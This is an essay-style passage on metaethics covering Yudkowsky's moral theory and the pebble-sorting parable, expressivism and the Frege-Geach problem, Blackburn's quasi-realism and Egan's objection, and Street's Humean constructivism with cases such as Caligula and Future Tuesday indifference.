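*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable in the same series, describes a species that cares most about building correct heaps of pebbles. Its members agree that 23 pebbles make a correct heap and 8 do not, but they can't say why. A leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and centuries later his people concluded that it wasn't and scattered it. A nuclear war between two countries over heaps of 1,957 ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

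The reader can see that a heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles, so heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are incorrect. Given what the pebble-sorters mean by "correct", the Heap Relativists among them are mistaken to say that opinions about heaps have merely drifted and that nothing makes 91 incorrect. But the other pebble-sorters are also mistaken to expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to share their taste in heaps. The machine could agree that 91 isn't prime without caring about it, just as a human can.

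Suppose Biko had used a different rule, under which heaps of 2, 3 and 5 are correct, and so is any larger heap that does not divide evenly into twos, threes or fives. This rule agrees with the prime rule on every heap from 2 to 48 but differs at 49. It also makes 91 and 1,957 correct. From Biko's heap alone, an observer couldn't tell whether he had made a mistake about primes or had correctly followed the other rule. The end of the war is better evidence, because the defenders of 1,957 gave way when they saw its factors, which would not have mattered to people who used the other rule.

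Yudkowsky thinks people disagree about what is morally right only if they mean the same function by "right" and at least one of them is mistaken about its output. If they mean different functions, he thinks they are talking about different things.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons from the early 1990s shows why. They adapted Hilary Putnam's example in which people on a planet called Twin Earth use the word "water" for a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. We would say that they mean something else by the word, not that they disagree with us about water.

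On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" to guide their actions and to praise and blame one another, just as we do. But suppose our use of the word tracks which acts have the best consequences, while theirs tracks which acts conform to certain duties. If a visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise to prevent a greater harm, and a local says it is wrong, they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons used this case against naturalist realists who thought "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it. On that view, the two speakers mean different things and may both be correct.

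Yudkowsky's theory has the same implication, which was Chappell's main objection to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a similar objection to simple subjectivism. If Jane says "Eating meat is wrong" and means only that she disapproves of it, and Eric says "It is permitted" and means only that he does not, both statements can be true, and the two only appear to disagree.

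In the discussion of the post *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky accepted this implication for aliens. He said that if a species favoured eating babies, a computer would be mistranslating if it rendered their word for this as "morality". Another commenter parodied the argument by applying it to Spaniards, whose word for ethics would then mean only honouring family duty. Defenders of slavery could likewise have said that abolitionists were talking about something other than morality.

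The parody shows that Yudkowsky needs a way to tell disagreement from mistranslation. In principle, he can ask whether the two sides would converge if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments. If the abolitionists' arguments would eventually have persuaded some defenders of slavery, those defenders were wrong to dismiss the arguments as changing the subject. But nobody can carry out this test in full, so people can easily use the theory as an excuse to stop listening.

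### How much people share

Yudkowsky answers that human beings probably have very similar functions because they share an evolved psychology. If three people find a pie, the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them. He therefore recommends treating human disputes as genuine disagreements until there is strong evidence otherwise. Two people who argue about abortion may have different beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or one may still be influenced by a religion he has rejected. He suggests that even psychopaths share our moral starting point if, with full information, they would choose to take a pill that made them care about others.

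The possibility of such mistakes also partly answers Chappell's objection that, on this theory, a person can be certain that her deepest values are right. She can still be wrong about what those values are and what follows from them. But Chappell thinks the person can also coherently wonder whether her values would be mistaken even after perfect reflection. Yudkowsky can interpret that only as doubt about whether the reflection was complete.

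The evidence for shared values is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1954 study in which Richard Brandt found that the Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes, and he thought different factual beliefs could not explain these differences. One difference concerned animals, as Hopi adults did not seem to object when children played roughly with captured birds, which often died.

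Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than among those in the North. They attributed this to a "culture of honor" that descendants of herders brought to the South and that permits harsh responses to small insults. John Doris and colleagues tentatively argued that this moral difference might well persist even if people were fully informed and thought clearly. Critics reply that these people may not have reflected enough on their views. The findings make it unsafe to assume that human functions are fundamentally the same, though they don't show that they differ.

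Even close similarity might not be enough. The two pebble rules agree on every heap from 2 to 48, but that wouldn't help people arguing about 49. Similarly, the cruel man's function may match his neighbours' on theft, promises and how to treat children, and differ only on animals. His neighbours would then be correct that his cruelty is wrong, in their sense of "wrong", but he could be equally correct that it isn't, in his sense, and their claim would give him no reason to stop.

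### Objective but not universal

Yudkowsky has called his theory real and objective, but not universal. It is objective in that f's output for an act does not depend on what anyone wants or believes at the time. It is not universal because other minds may use other functions. He prefers to call himself a moral cognitivist, someone who thinks moral claims can be true or false, and he denies being a relativist. He says a relativist would have to accept that eating babies would be right if people wanted to do it.

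Some of Yudkowsky's critics thought this was mostly a matter of words. One pointed out that he says "morality" where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have". *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* argues that his kind of realism is no different in practice from anti-realism, because aliens with different values would have no reason to change them on learning that he calls his own values "true goodness". It also argues that we have no reason to expect aliens to discover his values independently.

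Street's definition of realism supports the critics. On Yudkowsky's theory, cruelty would still be wrong if everyone came to enjoy it, but only because speakers' present values determine what "wrong" refers to. The theory therefore matches much of what realists say about imagined changes in our attitudes, but it does not make moral truth independent of those attitudes, as realists claim it is.

Chappell thinks that anyone who rejects that independence would do better to be an error theorist, because people who call an act wrong are trying to describe a standard outside themselves. *The error in the error theory* (2008) offers a way to resist this. It accepts that nothing has absolute moral authority, but argues that moral claims do not essentially presuppose such authority. Even if speakers assume it, the paper argues, their assumption is not part of what makes the claims true or false. The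 neighbour's claim that cruelty is wrong could then be true even if she mistakenly believed it had authority over every possible mind.

This would keep her claim true, but it would not explain how she and the man disagree if they mean different functions by "wrong". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some relativists answer that moral disagreement can be a conflict of attitudes rather than beliefs. She wants him to stop and he wants to continue, so they are opposed even if both are saying something true.

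## Value judgements as attitudes

Expressivists think the cruel man and his neighbour disagree because their attitudes clash. On the expressivist view, when the neighbour says "Kindness is better than cruelty", she voices a preference or a plan and isn't describing anything, including her own mind.

By contrast, "I prefer kindness" is a report about the speaker. It is true only if she prefers kindness, and the cruel man can agree that she does. But he can't accept "Kindness is better than cruelty" without changing his own preferences. The two sentences differ in the way that saying "I enjoyed that" after a concert differs from clapping. Someone who claps after a concert that bored her is insincere, but her clapping isn't false.

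Charles Stevenson, who developed an early version of the theory, called such clashes disagreements in attitude. In one of his examples, two people have agreed to dine together, and one wants a restaurant with music while the other does not. They may agree on every fact about the restaurants, but they can't both get their way. If they only wanted different dishes, they wouldn't disagree, because each could order separately. The neighbour and the man disagree in the same way as the pair choosing a restaurant, since she wants the animals left alone and he wants to hurt them.

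People also disagree with the dead, whose actions they can no longer prevent. Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism explains this by treating value judgements as plans, including plans for circumstances the planner will never face. Someone who calls a Viking raid wrong has a plan for the Viking's position that rules out raiding. The Viking's plan was to raid, so the two plans conflict even though neither person can affect the other. Similarly, the neighbour's plan for being in the cruel man's position, and enjoying suffering as he does, is not to hurt the animals.

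Treating value judgements as attitudes gives a natural account of Moral Twin Earth. The visitor from Earth favours breaking the promise and the local opposes it, so they disagree even if different properties regulate their use of "right".

### The Frege-Geach problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early and blunt form of the theory, published by A. J. Ayer in 1936. Ayer thought that "Stealing money is wrong" is neither true nor false, because saying it is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. But people also use "wrong" without disapproving of anything, as when someone who may have no view yet asks "Is stealing wrong?"

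In the 1960s, Peter Geach, who drew on the logician Gottlob Frege, turned this into a lasting problem for expressivists. Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. According to the expressivist, the first premise expresses disapproval of lying. But the words "lying is wrong" also appear in the second premise, which even someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept. If the words have different meanings in the two premises, the argument is no better than this one: Ann is at the bank; if Ann is at the bank, her feet are wet; so her feet are wet. That conclusion doesn't follow if "bank" means a place that holds money in the first premise and the side of a river in the second.

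An expressivist therefore has to find one meaning for "lying is wrong" that fits both premises, and explain why it is inconsistent to accept the premises but reject the conclusion.

Gibbard proposed a solution in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) and developed it in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). He began with a common way of representing factual beliefs. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a belief rules out some of these worlds. For example, the belief that it is raining rules out every world in which it is dry. Gibbard added complete plans, which specify what to do in every possible situation. Nobody has a complete plan, but anyone with a view about what to do rules some out. A person's beliefs and values together rule out some combinations of a world and a plan.

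The facts make no difference to the argument about lying, so we can ignore the worlds for now. (Gibbard's own account of "wrong" also involves guilt and anger, but here we can treat a wrong act as one that a plan forbids.) There are four types of plan:

| Plan | Lying | Getting your brother to lie | Premise that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbids | Forbids | Neither |
| B | Forbids | Permits | Second |
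| C | Permits | Forbids | First |
| D | Permits | Permits | First |

Only plan A is consistent with both premises, and it already forbids getting your brother to lie, so the conclusion excludes nothing further. Someone who accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion would exclude A as well, leaving no possible plan. "Lying is wrong" has the same meaning throughout because it always separates A and B from C and D. Asserting it excludes C and D, while asserting only the second premise excludes B, which a speaker can do without disapproving of lying.

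Worlds matter when an argument mixes facts with values. Suppose the neighbour doesn't know whether fish feel pain, but accepts that if they do, it is wrong to hook them for fun. She excludes every pair in which fish feel pain and the plan permits hooking them for fun. If she then learns that fish do feel pain, she also excludes every pair in which they don't. In all the remaining pairs, fish feel pain and the plan forbids hooking them for fun. If she had learned only that fish feel pain, without accepting the conditional, she would have excluded worlds but no plans, which is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

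Critics reply that the pairs show which judgements are inconsistent without explaining why. Nicholas Unwin's negation problem, from 1999, is the best-known form of this objection. We can put "not" in three places in the sentence "She thinks stealing is wrong":

- She does *not* think stealing is wrong.
- She thinks stealing is *not* wrong.
- She thinks *not* stealing is wrong.

"She disapproves of stealing" has only two places for a "not". She may not disapprove of stealing, or she may disapprove of not stealing. Neither is the same as thinking that stealing is not wrong. Expressivists can say that this judgement expresses another attitude, such as tolerance, but then they have to explain why disapproving of stealing and tolerating it is inconsistent and not just a case of mixed feelings. Believing that it is raining is inconsistent with believing that it is not raining because the two beliefs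 cannot both be true. This explanation does not work for disapproval and tolerance, because they are different attitudes to the same thing.

Gibbard took it as basic that forbidding an act disagrees with permitting it. This is defensible, because everyone has to take some kind of disagreement as basic, including the kind between believing something and denying it. Mark Schroeder looked for a deeper explanation in *Being For* (2008). He developed a version of expressivism in which a single attitude underlies all moral judgements, which solves the negation problem. But he concluded that extending it to the rest of language required very implausible claims, such as that ordinary factual beliefs consist of the same attitude.

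*I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) takes a hybrid approach, treating a moral judgement as a combination of an attitude and an ordinary belief. The attitude rules out certain standards of conduct, and the belief concerns what the remaining standards require. Someone who judges that she must give to charity believes that every standard she has not ruled out would require it. These beliefs can contradict one another just as other beliefs can.

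### Sounding like a realist

Ayer's theory implies that ordinary speakers are mistaken when they call moral claims true. Simon Blackburn thought ordinary moral language was in good order, and in 1984 he set out to show that an expressivist could talk in the same way, a project he called quasi-realism. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains that the project starts from a minimalist theory of truth, on which saying that something is true adds nothing to saying it. "It is true that stealing is wrong" and "It is a fact that stealing is wrong" then express the same disapproval as "Stealing is wrong", so a quasi-realist can sincerely assert all three.

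She can also say, "Cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it." Blackburn interprets this as a moral claim, although it sounds like a statement of realism. The neighbour imagines a town in which everyone, including her, has come to enjoy cruelty, and she disapproves of it based on the attitudes she has now, not the ones she would have if she lived there. Someone who said that cruelty would be fine if everyone approved would be expressing a different and rather unpleasant attitude, on which an animal's protection depends on public opinion.

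Yudkowsky's account of the same sentence implies that people whose values had changed that much would mean something else by "wrong", whereas Blackburn's implies that they would disagree with the neighbour about cruelty.

A realist may object that she was asking what *makes* cruelty wrong, not how someone feels about an imaginary town. Blackburn can answer that the animals' pain makes it wrong, which is itself a moral claim. The realist wants to know whether the pain really has this significance apart from all moral attitudes. Blackburn denies that this is a further question. People who think it is one will find his account incomplete, however many realist sentences he can accommodate.

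### Ranking whole sets of values

People have attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn says that he admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and that people who lack them form bad opinions. He also uses such standards to explain objectivity. According to Kantymir, he thinks a moral claim is objective when the person making it is "sensitive to the right aspects of the situation, and in the right way". Deciding which aspects are right is also a value judgement.

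In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2021) turns this into a ranking of outlooks. A person's outlook includes all her value judgements, even those about how to form value judgements. From a judge's perspective, one outlook is better than another if her standards for forming judgements, together with the facts, imply that it is. She can rank other people's outlooks and compare her own with one she might adopt.

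By the neighbour's standards, the cruel man does well on information, because he knows exactly what he does to the animals, and he may do well on coherence too. But he does badly on sensitivity, because their suffering only entertains him. So she ranks his outlook below her own if she cares enough about sensitivity.

Her own outlook can also fall short of her standards. Suppose she buys factory-farmed meat and turns off the television whenever a documentary shows a slaughterhouse. She admires being informed, but she is avoiding information that might change her opinion about meat. If the man has watched how animals die, she has to admit that his outlook is better than hers in that respect. The ranking may also have gaps. Gamester imagines two people, one better informed and the other more coherent, and a judge whose standards do not establish how much each quality counts. By that judge's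 standards, neither outlook is better overall.

The standards themselves can change. Blackburn borrows Otto Neurath's comparison with sailors repairing their boat at sea, who can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. The neighbour might start by seeking information about fish, become more sensitive to animals unlike herself, and end up valuing imagination more than she used to. Gamester counts an outlook as reachable if a series of steps leads to it, each an improvement by the standards held at that stage. The neighbour's first outlook need not approve of her last. Ord raised this possibility as an objection to Yudkowsky.

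This approach also allows the neighbour to say that the man has a reason to stop even if nothing he cares about supports one, which Street cannot say. But the neighbour's claim expresses her own plan for someone in his position, and he can reject it. If he admires toughness and despises sensitivity, he will rank his outlook above hers. A quasi-realist does not have to conclude that the two outlooks are equally good, because "equally good" is itself a value judgement, which she rejects. The neighbour's ranking is still better by her own standard, but that standard concerns how people respond to suffering. She doesn't think her admiration is what makes sensitivity good.

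### Egan's argument

Blackburn uses the same standards to explain moral doubt. When the neighbour says, "I think fishing is wrong, but I might be mistaken," she is allowing that she might change her mind if she were better informed, more imaginative or otherwise improved. She is not comparing her attitude with a moral fact.

Andy Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) argues that this explanation fails for a person's deepest values. Egan calls a judgement stable if no change that its holder would regard as an improvement would lead the holder to abandon it. As Ridge points out, the most useful version of this definition considers a whole series of changes and asks whether the person would endorse each one at the time. Suppose the cruel man's approval of cruelty is stable in this sense, and so is the neighbour's disapproval. The argument then runs as follows:

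1. The neighbour can think that the man's judgement is stable but mistaken. He would never give it up through changes *he* regarded as improvements, but he might through changes that *she* regards as improvements.
2. On Blackburn's account, her own judgement could be mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to give it up.
3. The changes she regards as improvements are the ones that count when she applies this test to herself. If her judgement is stable, none of them would lead her to give it up.
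4. She can therefore know in advance that no stable judgement of hers is mistaken, though she can't say the same about his.
5. But she has no good reason to think that she is special in this way.

Blackburn had said that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself from the defects he saw in others. Egan argues that Blackburn's own theory grants him this exemption. Anyone else who accepted the theory could claim the same exemption, which makes it look worthless.

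Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. The first is that a judgement of mine is true if nothing *I could recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn rejects this, since he might be too dull or stubborn to recognise an improvement. The second is that the judgement is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. He accepts this, but it gives him no special protection from error. The neighbour could likewise worry that she is so set in her views that she would mistake a real improvement for corruption.

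Ridge agrees that Egan's wording shifts between the two claims, but he thinks the reply does not solve the main difficulty. An expressivist has to say what state of mind someone is in when she thinks, "My judgement is stable, but it might be mistaken." Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Blackburn had not done so. The neighbour can judge what is really an improvement only by her own standards, and a stable judgement passes by those standards.

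Ridge answers by distinguishing what *would* happen from what *could*. He is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he can't entirely rule out that a fairy would hold it up. Similarly, the neighbour can believe that no improvement would change her mind about cruelty while allowing a small chance that some consideration she hasn't imagined would. If she were certain that no such consideration existed, she would be smug, but Ridge thinks that would be her fault, not expressivism's.

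This shows how she can doubt whether her judgement is stable, but not how she can think that it is both stable *and* false. Gamester observes that although the pen might not fall, it couldn't both fall and not fall. On the expressivist account, it would involve the same sort of contradiction for her own judgement to be stable but false.

Bex-Priestley concludes that an expressivist must accept the conditional "If my judgement is stable, it is true", which no realist would accept. He considers this a minor failure of quasi-realism as Blackburn first described it. The neighbour can't tell from the conditional which of her judgements are stable, so she can still doubt every one of them. She can also think that many people are better at moral inquiry than she is. She only has to deny that she holds a false value that she could never correct in a way she would endorse. Bex-Priestley thinks that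 worrying about this possibility would damage ordinary moral thought more than ruling it out would.

It is still odd that the guarantee depends on who is thinking. Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), tries to make the problem less pressing by considering clever aliens in a remote galaxy whose morality strikes us as horrible. He sees no point in calling them wrong and himself right, because moral argument is for people who have to live together. Gamester objects that the aliens might come to Earth. Lenman's reason also doesn't apply to the cruel man, whose neighbours already have to live with him.

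Gamester's own solution depends on who the opponent is. If the man's outlook is worse than the neighbour's by her standards, she has reason to trust hers more because he is insensitive, not because it is hers. But if she disagrees about abortion with a friend who is just as informed, sensitive and coherent, it would be arbitrary to favour her own outlook. Gamester proposes that if such disagreements would survive all improvement on both sides, the question has no determinate answer, just as there may be no determinate answer to whether a reddish-orange patch is red.

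If many moral disputes were like this, very few moral questions would have answers. Gamester doubts that many are. He thinks, for example, that people who defend eating meat probably lack some information, sensitivity or coherence, and that he ought to be less confident in his own view if they don't. His proposal removes the smugness between people who respect each other's ways of thinking. But the neighbour's standards, as improved by reflection, determine whose outlook counts as reasonable. The cruel man could use his own standards instead and judge her outlook unreasonable.

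### Is quasi-realism different from realism?

The more successfully quasi-realists imitate realists, the harder it is to say what they deny. Both say that cruelty is wrong, that this is true, that it is a fact, and that it would be a fact whatever anyone thought. James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Once quasi-realists read "true" in a minimalist way, they can read "fact", "property" and "belief" the same way, which leaves no word for stating the disagreement.

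According to Golub, in *metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, Dreier's own answer was that a realist would mention moral facts or properties when explaining what it is to have a moral belief, whereas an expressivist would mention only desire-like attitudes. If asked why the neighbour counts as thinking that cruelty is *wrong*, and not merely unusual, the realist would say that her thought is about wrongness, and the expressivist would say that she is against cruelty. The expressivist might add that cruelty is wrong, but only as a moral opinion of his own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* similarly describes the quasi-realist as denying that moral facts explain anything. Harman's case of the burning cat was also about whether moral facts explain anything.

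Error theorists don't use moral facts to explain moral beliefs either, but they aren't expressivists, so the test needs to mention description as well as facts. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, considers Dreier's answer almost correct but in need of refinement. If Bex-Priestley is right, realists and expressivists also differ in what they can say within morality, because only the realist can allow that her own stable judgements might be false.

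Street argued in 2011 that quasi-realists inherit realism's problem with evolution. If the neighbour says that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone's attitudes are, she too has to explain why evolved attitudes would match this truth. She could give a third-factor reply, which claims that suffering really does matter, but on her own theory that claim only expresses the attitude whose reliability is in question. She could avoid the challenge by saying that what matters depends on people's attitudes, but then she would have to give up her claim about cruelty, which quasi-realism was supposed to preserve.

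Quasi-realists can reply that whether someone's values are reliable is a moral question, which people have to answer by using some of their values to examine others. Bex-Priestley adds that expressivists cannot coherently regard themselves as permanently cut off from moral truth, so they don't need to answer a sceptic who says that they might be. This argument concerns what expressivists can consistently think. It isn't evidence that evolution gave them reliable values, since reflective creatures that had evolved like lions could make the same argument.

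## Ranking values by their coherence

In her own theory, Street gives up the claim that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone's attitudes are. She is a Humean constructivist, so she thinks a person's reasons follow from that person's values and the facts. On her view, the cruel man has a reason to stop if the judgement that he does would survive scrutiny from his practical standpoint, which consists of all his other evaluative attitudes. The judgement is then true for him even if he has never considered it.

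Sebo (2009), in *What is Constructivism?*, explains how constructivism differs from expressivism. Expressivists think the neighbour always voices her own attitudes when she makes a moral claim, whereas constructivists think she can also describe someone else's, so she can tell the man what his values commit him to.

*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) discusses Street's example of two simple organisms. One values only its own survival, and the other only its own death. Each comes across a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. The first has a reason to leave the plant alone, and the second has a reason to eat it. On Street's view, neither is mistaken in what it values, because there is no standard outside an agent's own values, and each organism has only one value, with no other to check it against.

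People have many values, so they can be wrong about their reasons in more ways. They can get the facts wrong. If a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and only a plane will get her there in time, she has a reason to take a plane even if she thinks the train would do. They can also misjudge how much something matters to them. Street imagines a smoker, Alex, who badly wants to finish certain projects in his seventies. If he treats his future health as a minor matter when he lights a cigarette, he underestimates how important it is *to him*.

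### Valuing and desiring

Street thinks that valuing something is more demanding than wanting it, because it requires seeing some reason to do what you know is necessary to achieve it. A man can still want a cigarette even if he knows he would have to walk to the shop in the rain to get one and sees no reason to go. But if someone says that he must be home by midnight, knows that the last train is the only way to get there, and insists that he has no reason to catch it, Street would say that he has not really judged that he must be home, just as someone without children is not really a parent.

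She needs this to be a point about what valuing is. If "take the means to your ends" were a rule that everyone ought to obey regardless of their attitudes, at least one value would not come from anyone's standpoint, and her theory would be false. By treating the rule as part of valuing, she can use it without assuming that anything is valuable.

It is harder to say what else follows from a standpoint. Schwartz and Velasco proposed a more exact account of "ought" for constructivists in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (2018), because they thought the lack of one had left the theory's status unclear.

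### Preferences about preferences

Other philosophers and economists have studied how people evaluate their own motives, and their methods let us compare values within one mind. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack other desires. He compared two drug addicts with similar cravings, one who hates his craving and wants it to stop controlling him, and another who is happy with it. He also imagined a therapist who wants to feel a craving for a drug, so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it. Frankfurt therefore gave most importance to a person's desires about which of her desires she acts on.

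Richard Jeffrey put the idea in terms of rankings in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but also prefer being someone who prefers abstaining. She doesn't contradict herself, because the first preference compares actions and the second compares states of mind.

| Person | Preference | Attitude to that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant smoker | Smoking over abstaining | Would rather prefer abstaining |
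| Contented smoker | Smoking over abstaining | Glad to have it |
| Ashamed landlord | Tenants from his own ethnic group over others | Would rather not care about ethnicity |
| Proud landlord | Tenants from his own ethnic group over others | Glad to have it |

The two landlords may turn away the same people, but the ashamed landlord ranks his prejudice below the fairness he lacks. If he overcame it, his values would improve by his own standard, whereas the proud landlord would think losing his prejudice had made him worse.

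Amartya Sen generalised this in *Rational Fools* (1977). He suggested that a morality should rank whole preference rankings, and should do more than pick out the best one. Suppose the ashamed landlord can let a flat to a man from his own group with poor references, let it to a man from another group with good references, or leave it empty. Three options can be put in six different orders, if we ignore ties. He might judge these three of them as follows:

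1. Best: good references, poor references, empty.
2. Worse: poor references, good references, empty.
3. Worst: poor references, empty, good references.

At the moment he would rather lose the rent than let the flat to the man from the other group. If he moves from the third order to the second, he is still prejudiced, but he has made progress by his own standard.

A higher-order preference can also be the one that needs correcting. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty about it. Huck thinks a better boy would turn Jim in, so he ranks obedience above his own sympathy. Most readers think his sympathy is the better motive.

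Street's theory gives priority to a person's most strongly held judgements, the ones that support and are supported by many of his others, so the higher level has no automatic authority. This might vindicate Huck's sympathy, if his loyalty to Jim is connected to most of what he cares about and his belief in slavery is a lesson he has merely absorbed. But it might also vindicate his guilt, if he had taken that lesson more to heart.

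### A cycle with three repairs

Coherence can also show that something is wrong with a set of values without showing what to change. For example, a woman who wants to leave her money to one cause might have circular preferences. She prefers an animal shelter to a food bank, because animals can't ask for help. She prefers the food bank to a playground, because hunger is worse than boredom. And she prefers the playground to the shelter, because she thinks children matter more than animals.

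Each preference is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. Like the student who priced his bets inconsistently, she could pay for one change after another and end up where she started.

Reversing any one of the preferences would make them consistent:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Shelter over food bank | Food bank, playground, shelter |
| Food bank over playground | Playground, shelter, food bank |
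| Playground over shelter | Shelter, food bank, playground |

Every cause comes first in one order and last in another. Coherence rules out her present preferences, but all three orders are coherent. Each requires her to give up just one preference, so she can't choose among them by changing her mind as little as possible. She could ask which order she would most like to have, as Sen's approach suggests. That would settle the matter unless she has no view or her preferences among the orders also form a circle.

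Street's priority for strongly held judgements would help if one of the woman's preferences were clearly weaker than the others. Greif doubts that Street is entitled to this rule. His example is Joe, who cares more about a long life than about the pleasure of smoking, but concludes from the pleasure of smoking that he needn't live long. Joe reasons badly, but he still values something, so the priority of stronger values is not part of what valuing is. If Street says that people *ought* to start from their strongest values, Greif argues, she has assumed a value that her theory was supposed to construct. He also asks how to compare one strong value with several weaker ones. The sexuality of a lesbian who has not come out may conflict with her religion, her fear of rejection and much else, and we can't work out from the concept of valuing whether the weaker values jointly outweigh the stronger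 one.

This is a serious objection to Street's claim that her theory assumes no values, but it matters less for ranking values by the holder's standard. Most people want their deeper commitments to override their shallower ones, so for them the rule follows from their own standpoint. For people who don't want this, some conflicts between their values may have no answer.

Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, thinks the missing answers would be more widespread. He imagines a diner who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. According to Street, two judgements in such direct and conscious conflict don't count as judgements at all, so they give the diner no reasons. She therefore seems to have no reason to eat either dish, although both are tasty and nourishing.

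Street could point out that the diner also judges that she ought to have lunch. But under Street's rule, a reason for an end is also a reason for the means only if the means are *necessary*, and the soup is not necessary because the salad would do. Extending the rule to every *sufficient* means would be worse, because a hungry person would then have a reason to kill herself, since death would end her hunger. Levy considers the reply that this reason would be so slight that nobody would bother to mention it. But someone who loves her life may judge firmly that she has no reason at all to kill herself, and on Street's view such a deeply held judgement should prevail.

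Levy's argument works only if the diner has no other relevant attitudes. Real diners also value flavour, health and saving money, and these values would give them some reason to choose each dish. Similarly, the woman making her will cares about animals, hungry people and children, so she has a reason to support each cause, even if nothing makes any one cause the right choice.

### Coherent cruelty

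The cruel man's values fail the test of coherence if he is losing his daughter's trust by being cruel and her trust matters more to him than the cruelty, even if he has never noticed that she is frightened. If he has no such conflict and is glad to enjoy what he enjoys, his values pass.

Allan Gibbard described a more extreme case in 1999 while discussing Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from consistency. His Caligula aims to make other people suffer as much as possible, and he is perfectly coherent. The historical Caligula probably wasn't, since he presumably also wanted to stay alive, and officers of his own guard killed him after less than four years as emperor. Gibbard's character has no other aim that his cruelty could frustrate, so Street accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture people.

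Greif concludes that Caligula's conduct would be right on Street's theory. It would be right only in the sense that it follows from Caligula's values. His reasons don't give anyone else a reason to let him continue. If his subjects value their lives, they have excellent reason to overthrow him. The cruel man's neighbours may likewise have conclusive reason to take his animals away, even if he has no reason to hand them over.

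Greif classes the theory as a form of individual relativism. But for Street, the truth of a claim about a person's reasons depends on that person's standpoint, whoever is speaking. If one neighbour says that the man has a reason to stop and another says that he doesn't, they disagree about the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong.

Ranking different people's values by coherence would give strange results. A neighbour who condemns cruelty but buys factory-farmed meat has conflicting values, while a cruel man may have none. He would then rank above her, and she could raise her rank by ceasing to care about animals. Street's theory doesn't have this result, because it tests each of a person's values only against that person's other values.

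### Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit used a less wicked character against theories like Street's. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for any that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that he will be the one suffering and that the pain will be just as bad as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. If it is, and the man's attitudes are coherent, then some reasons don't come from an agent's attitudes.

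Street's reply, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), argued that such people seem much less irrational once we imagine them in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two versions of the man that she considers. One begins to care about his pain every Tuesday at midnight. His Monday self schedules the operation and his Tuesday self tries to cancel it, so he resembles two people fighting over one body. The other, whom Street calls Indy, remains indifferent on Tuesday itself. He feels the pain but it doesn't trouble him, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. If Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to have his operations then.

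The objection in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* is that Indy no longer has the attitude Parfit described. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference may therefore depend on how pain feels on different days and have nothing to do with Tuesdays as such. To test this, we can offer him two options:

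- On Tuesday, a machine gives him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays but doesn't normally experience any. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to it, and his choice looks as irrational as the one Parfit described.

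The objection shows that Indy's calm made the case too easy. But Street can accept that a man who chose Tuesday would be coherent and very odd. Everyone who finds his choice irrational dislikes suffering on any day, so we would expect it to seem irrational to us even if Street were right. This explains the intuition without showing that it is false, so Berker's reply about Caligula can be made here too.

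In practice, coherence would count against this indifference in nearly anyone who had it, because most people want to be able to work and see their friends on Tuesdays, and think it silly to treat two days differently because of their names. On the Humean view, as Walden describes it, if someone without such attitudes is coherently indifferent to her pain on Tuesdays, or to other people's suffering, we have no ground for saying that she still has a reason to avoid the pain or relieve the suffering.

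### Does everyone have reason to accept constructivism?

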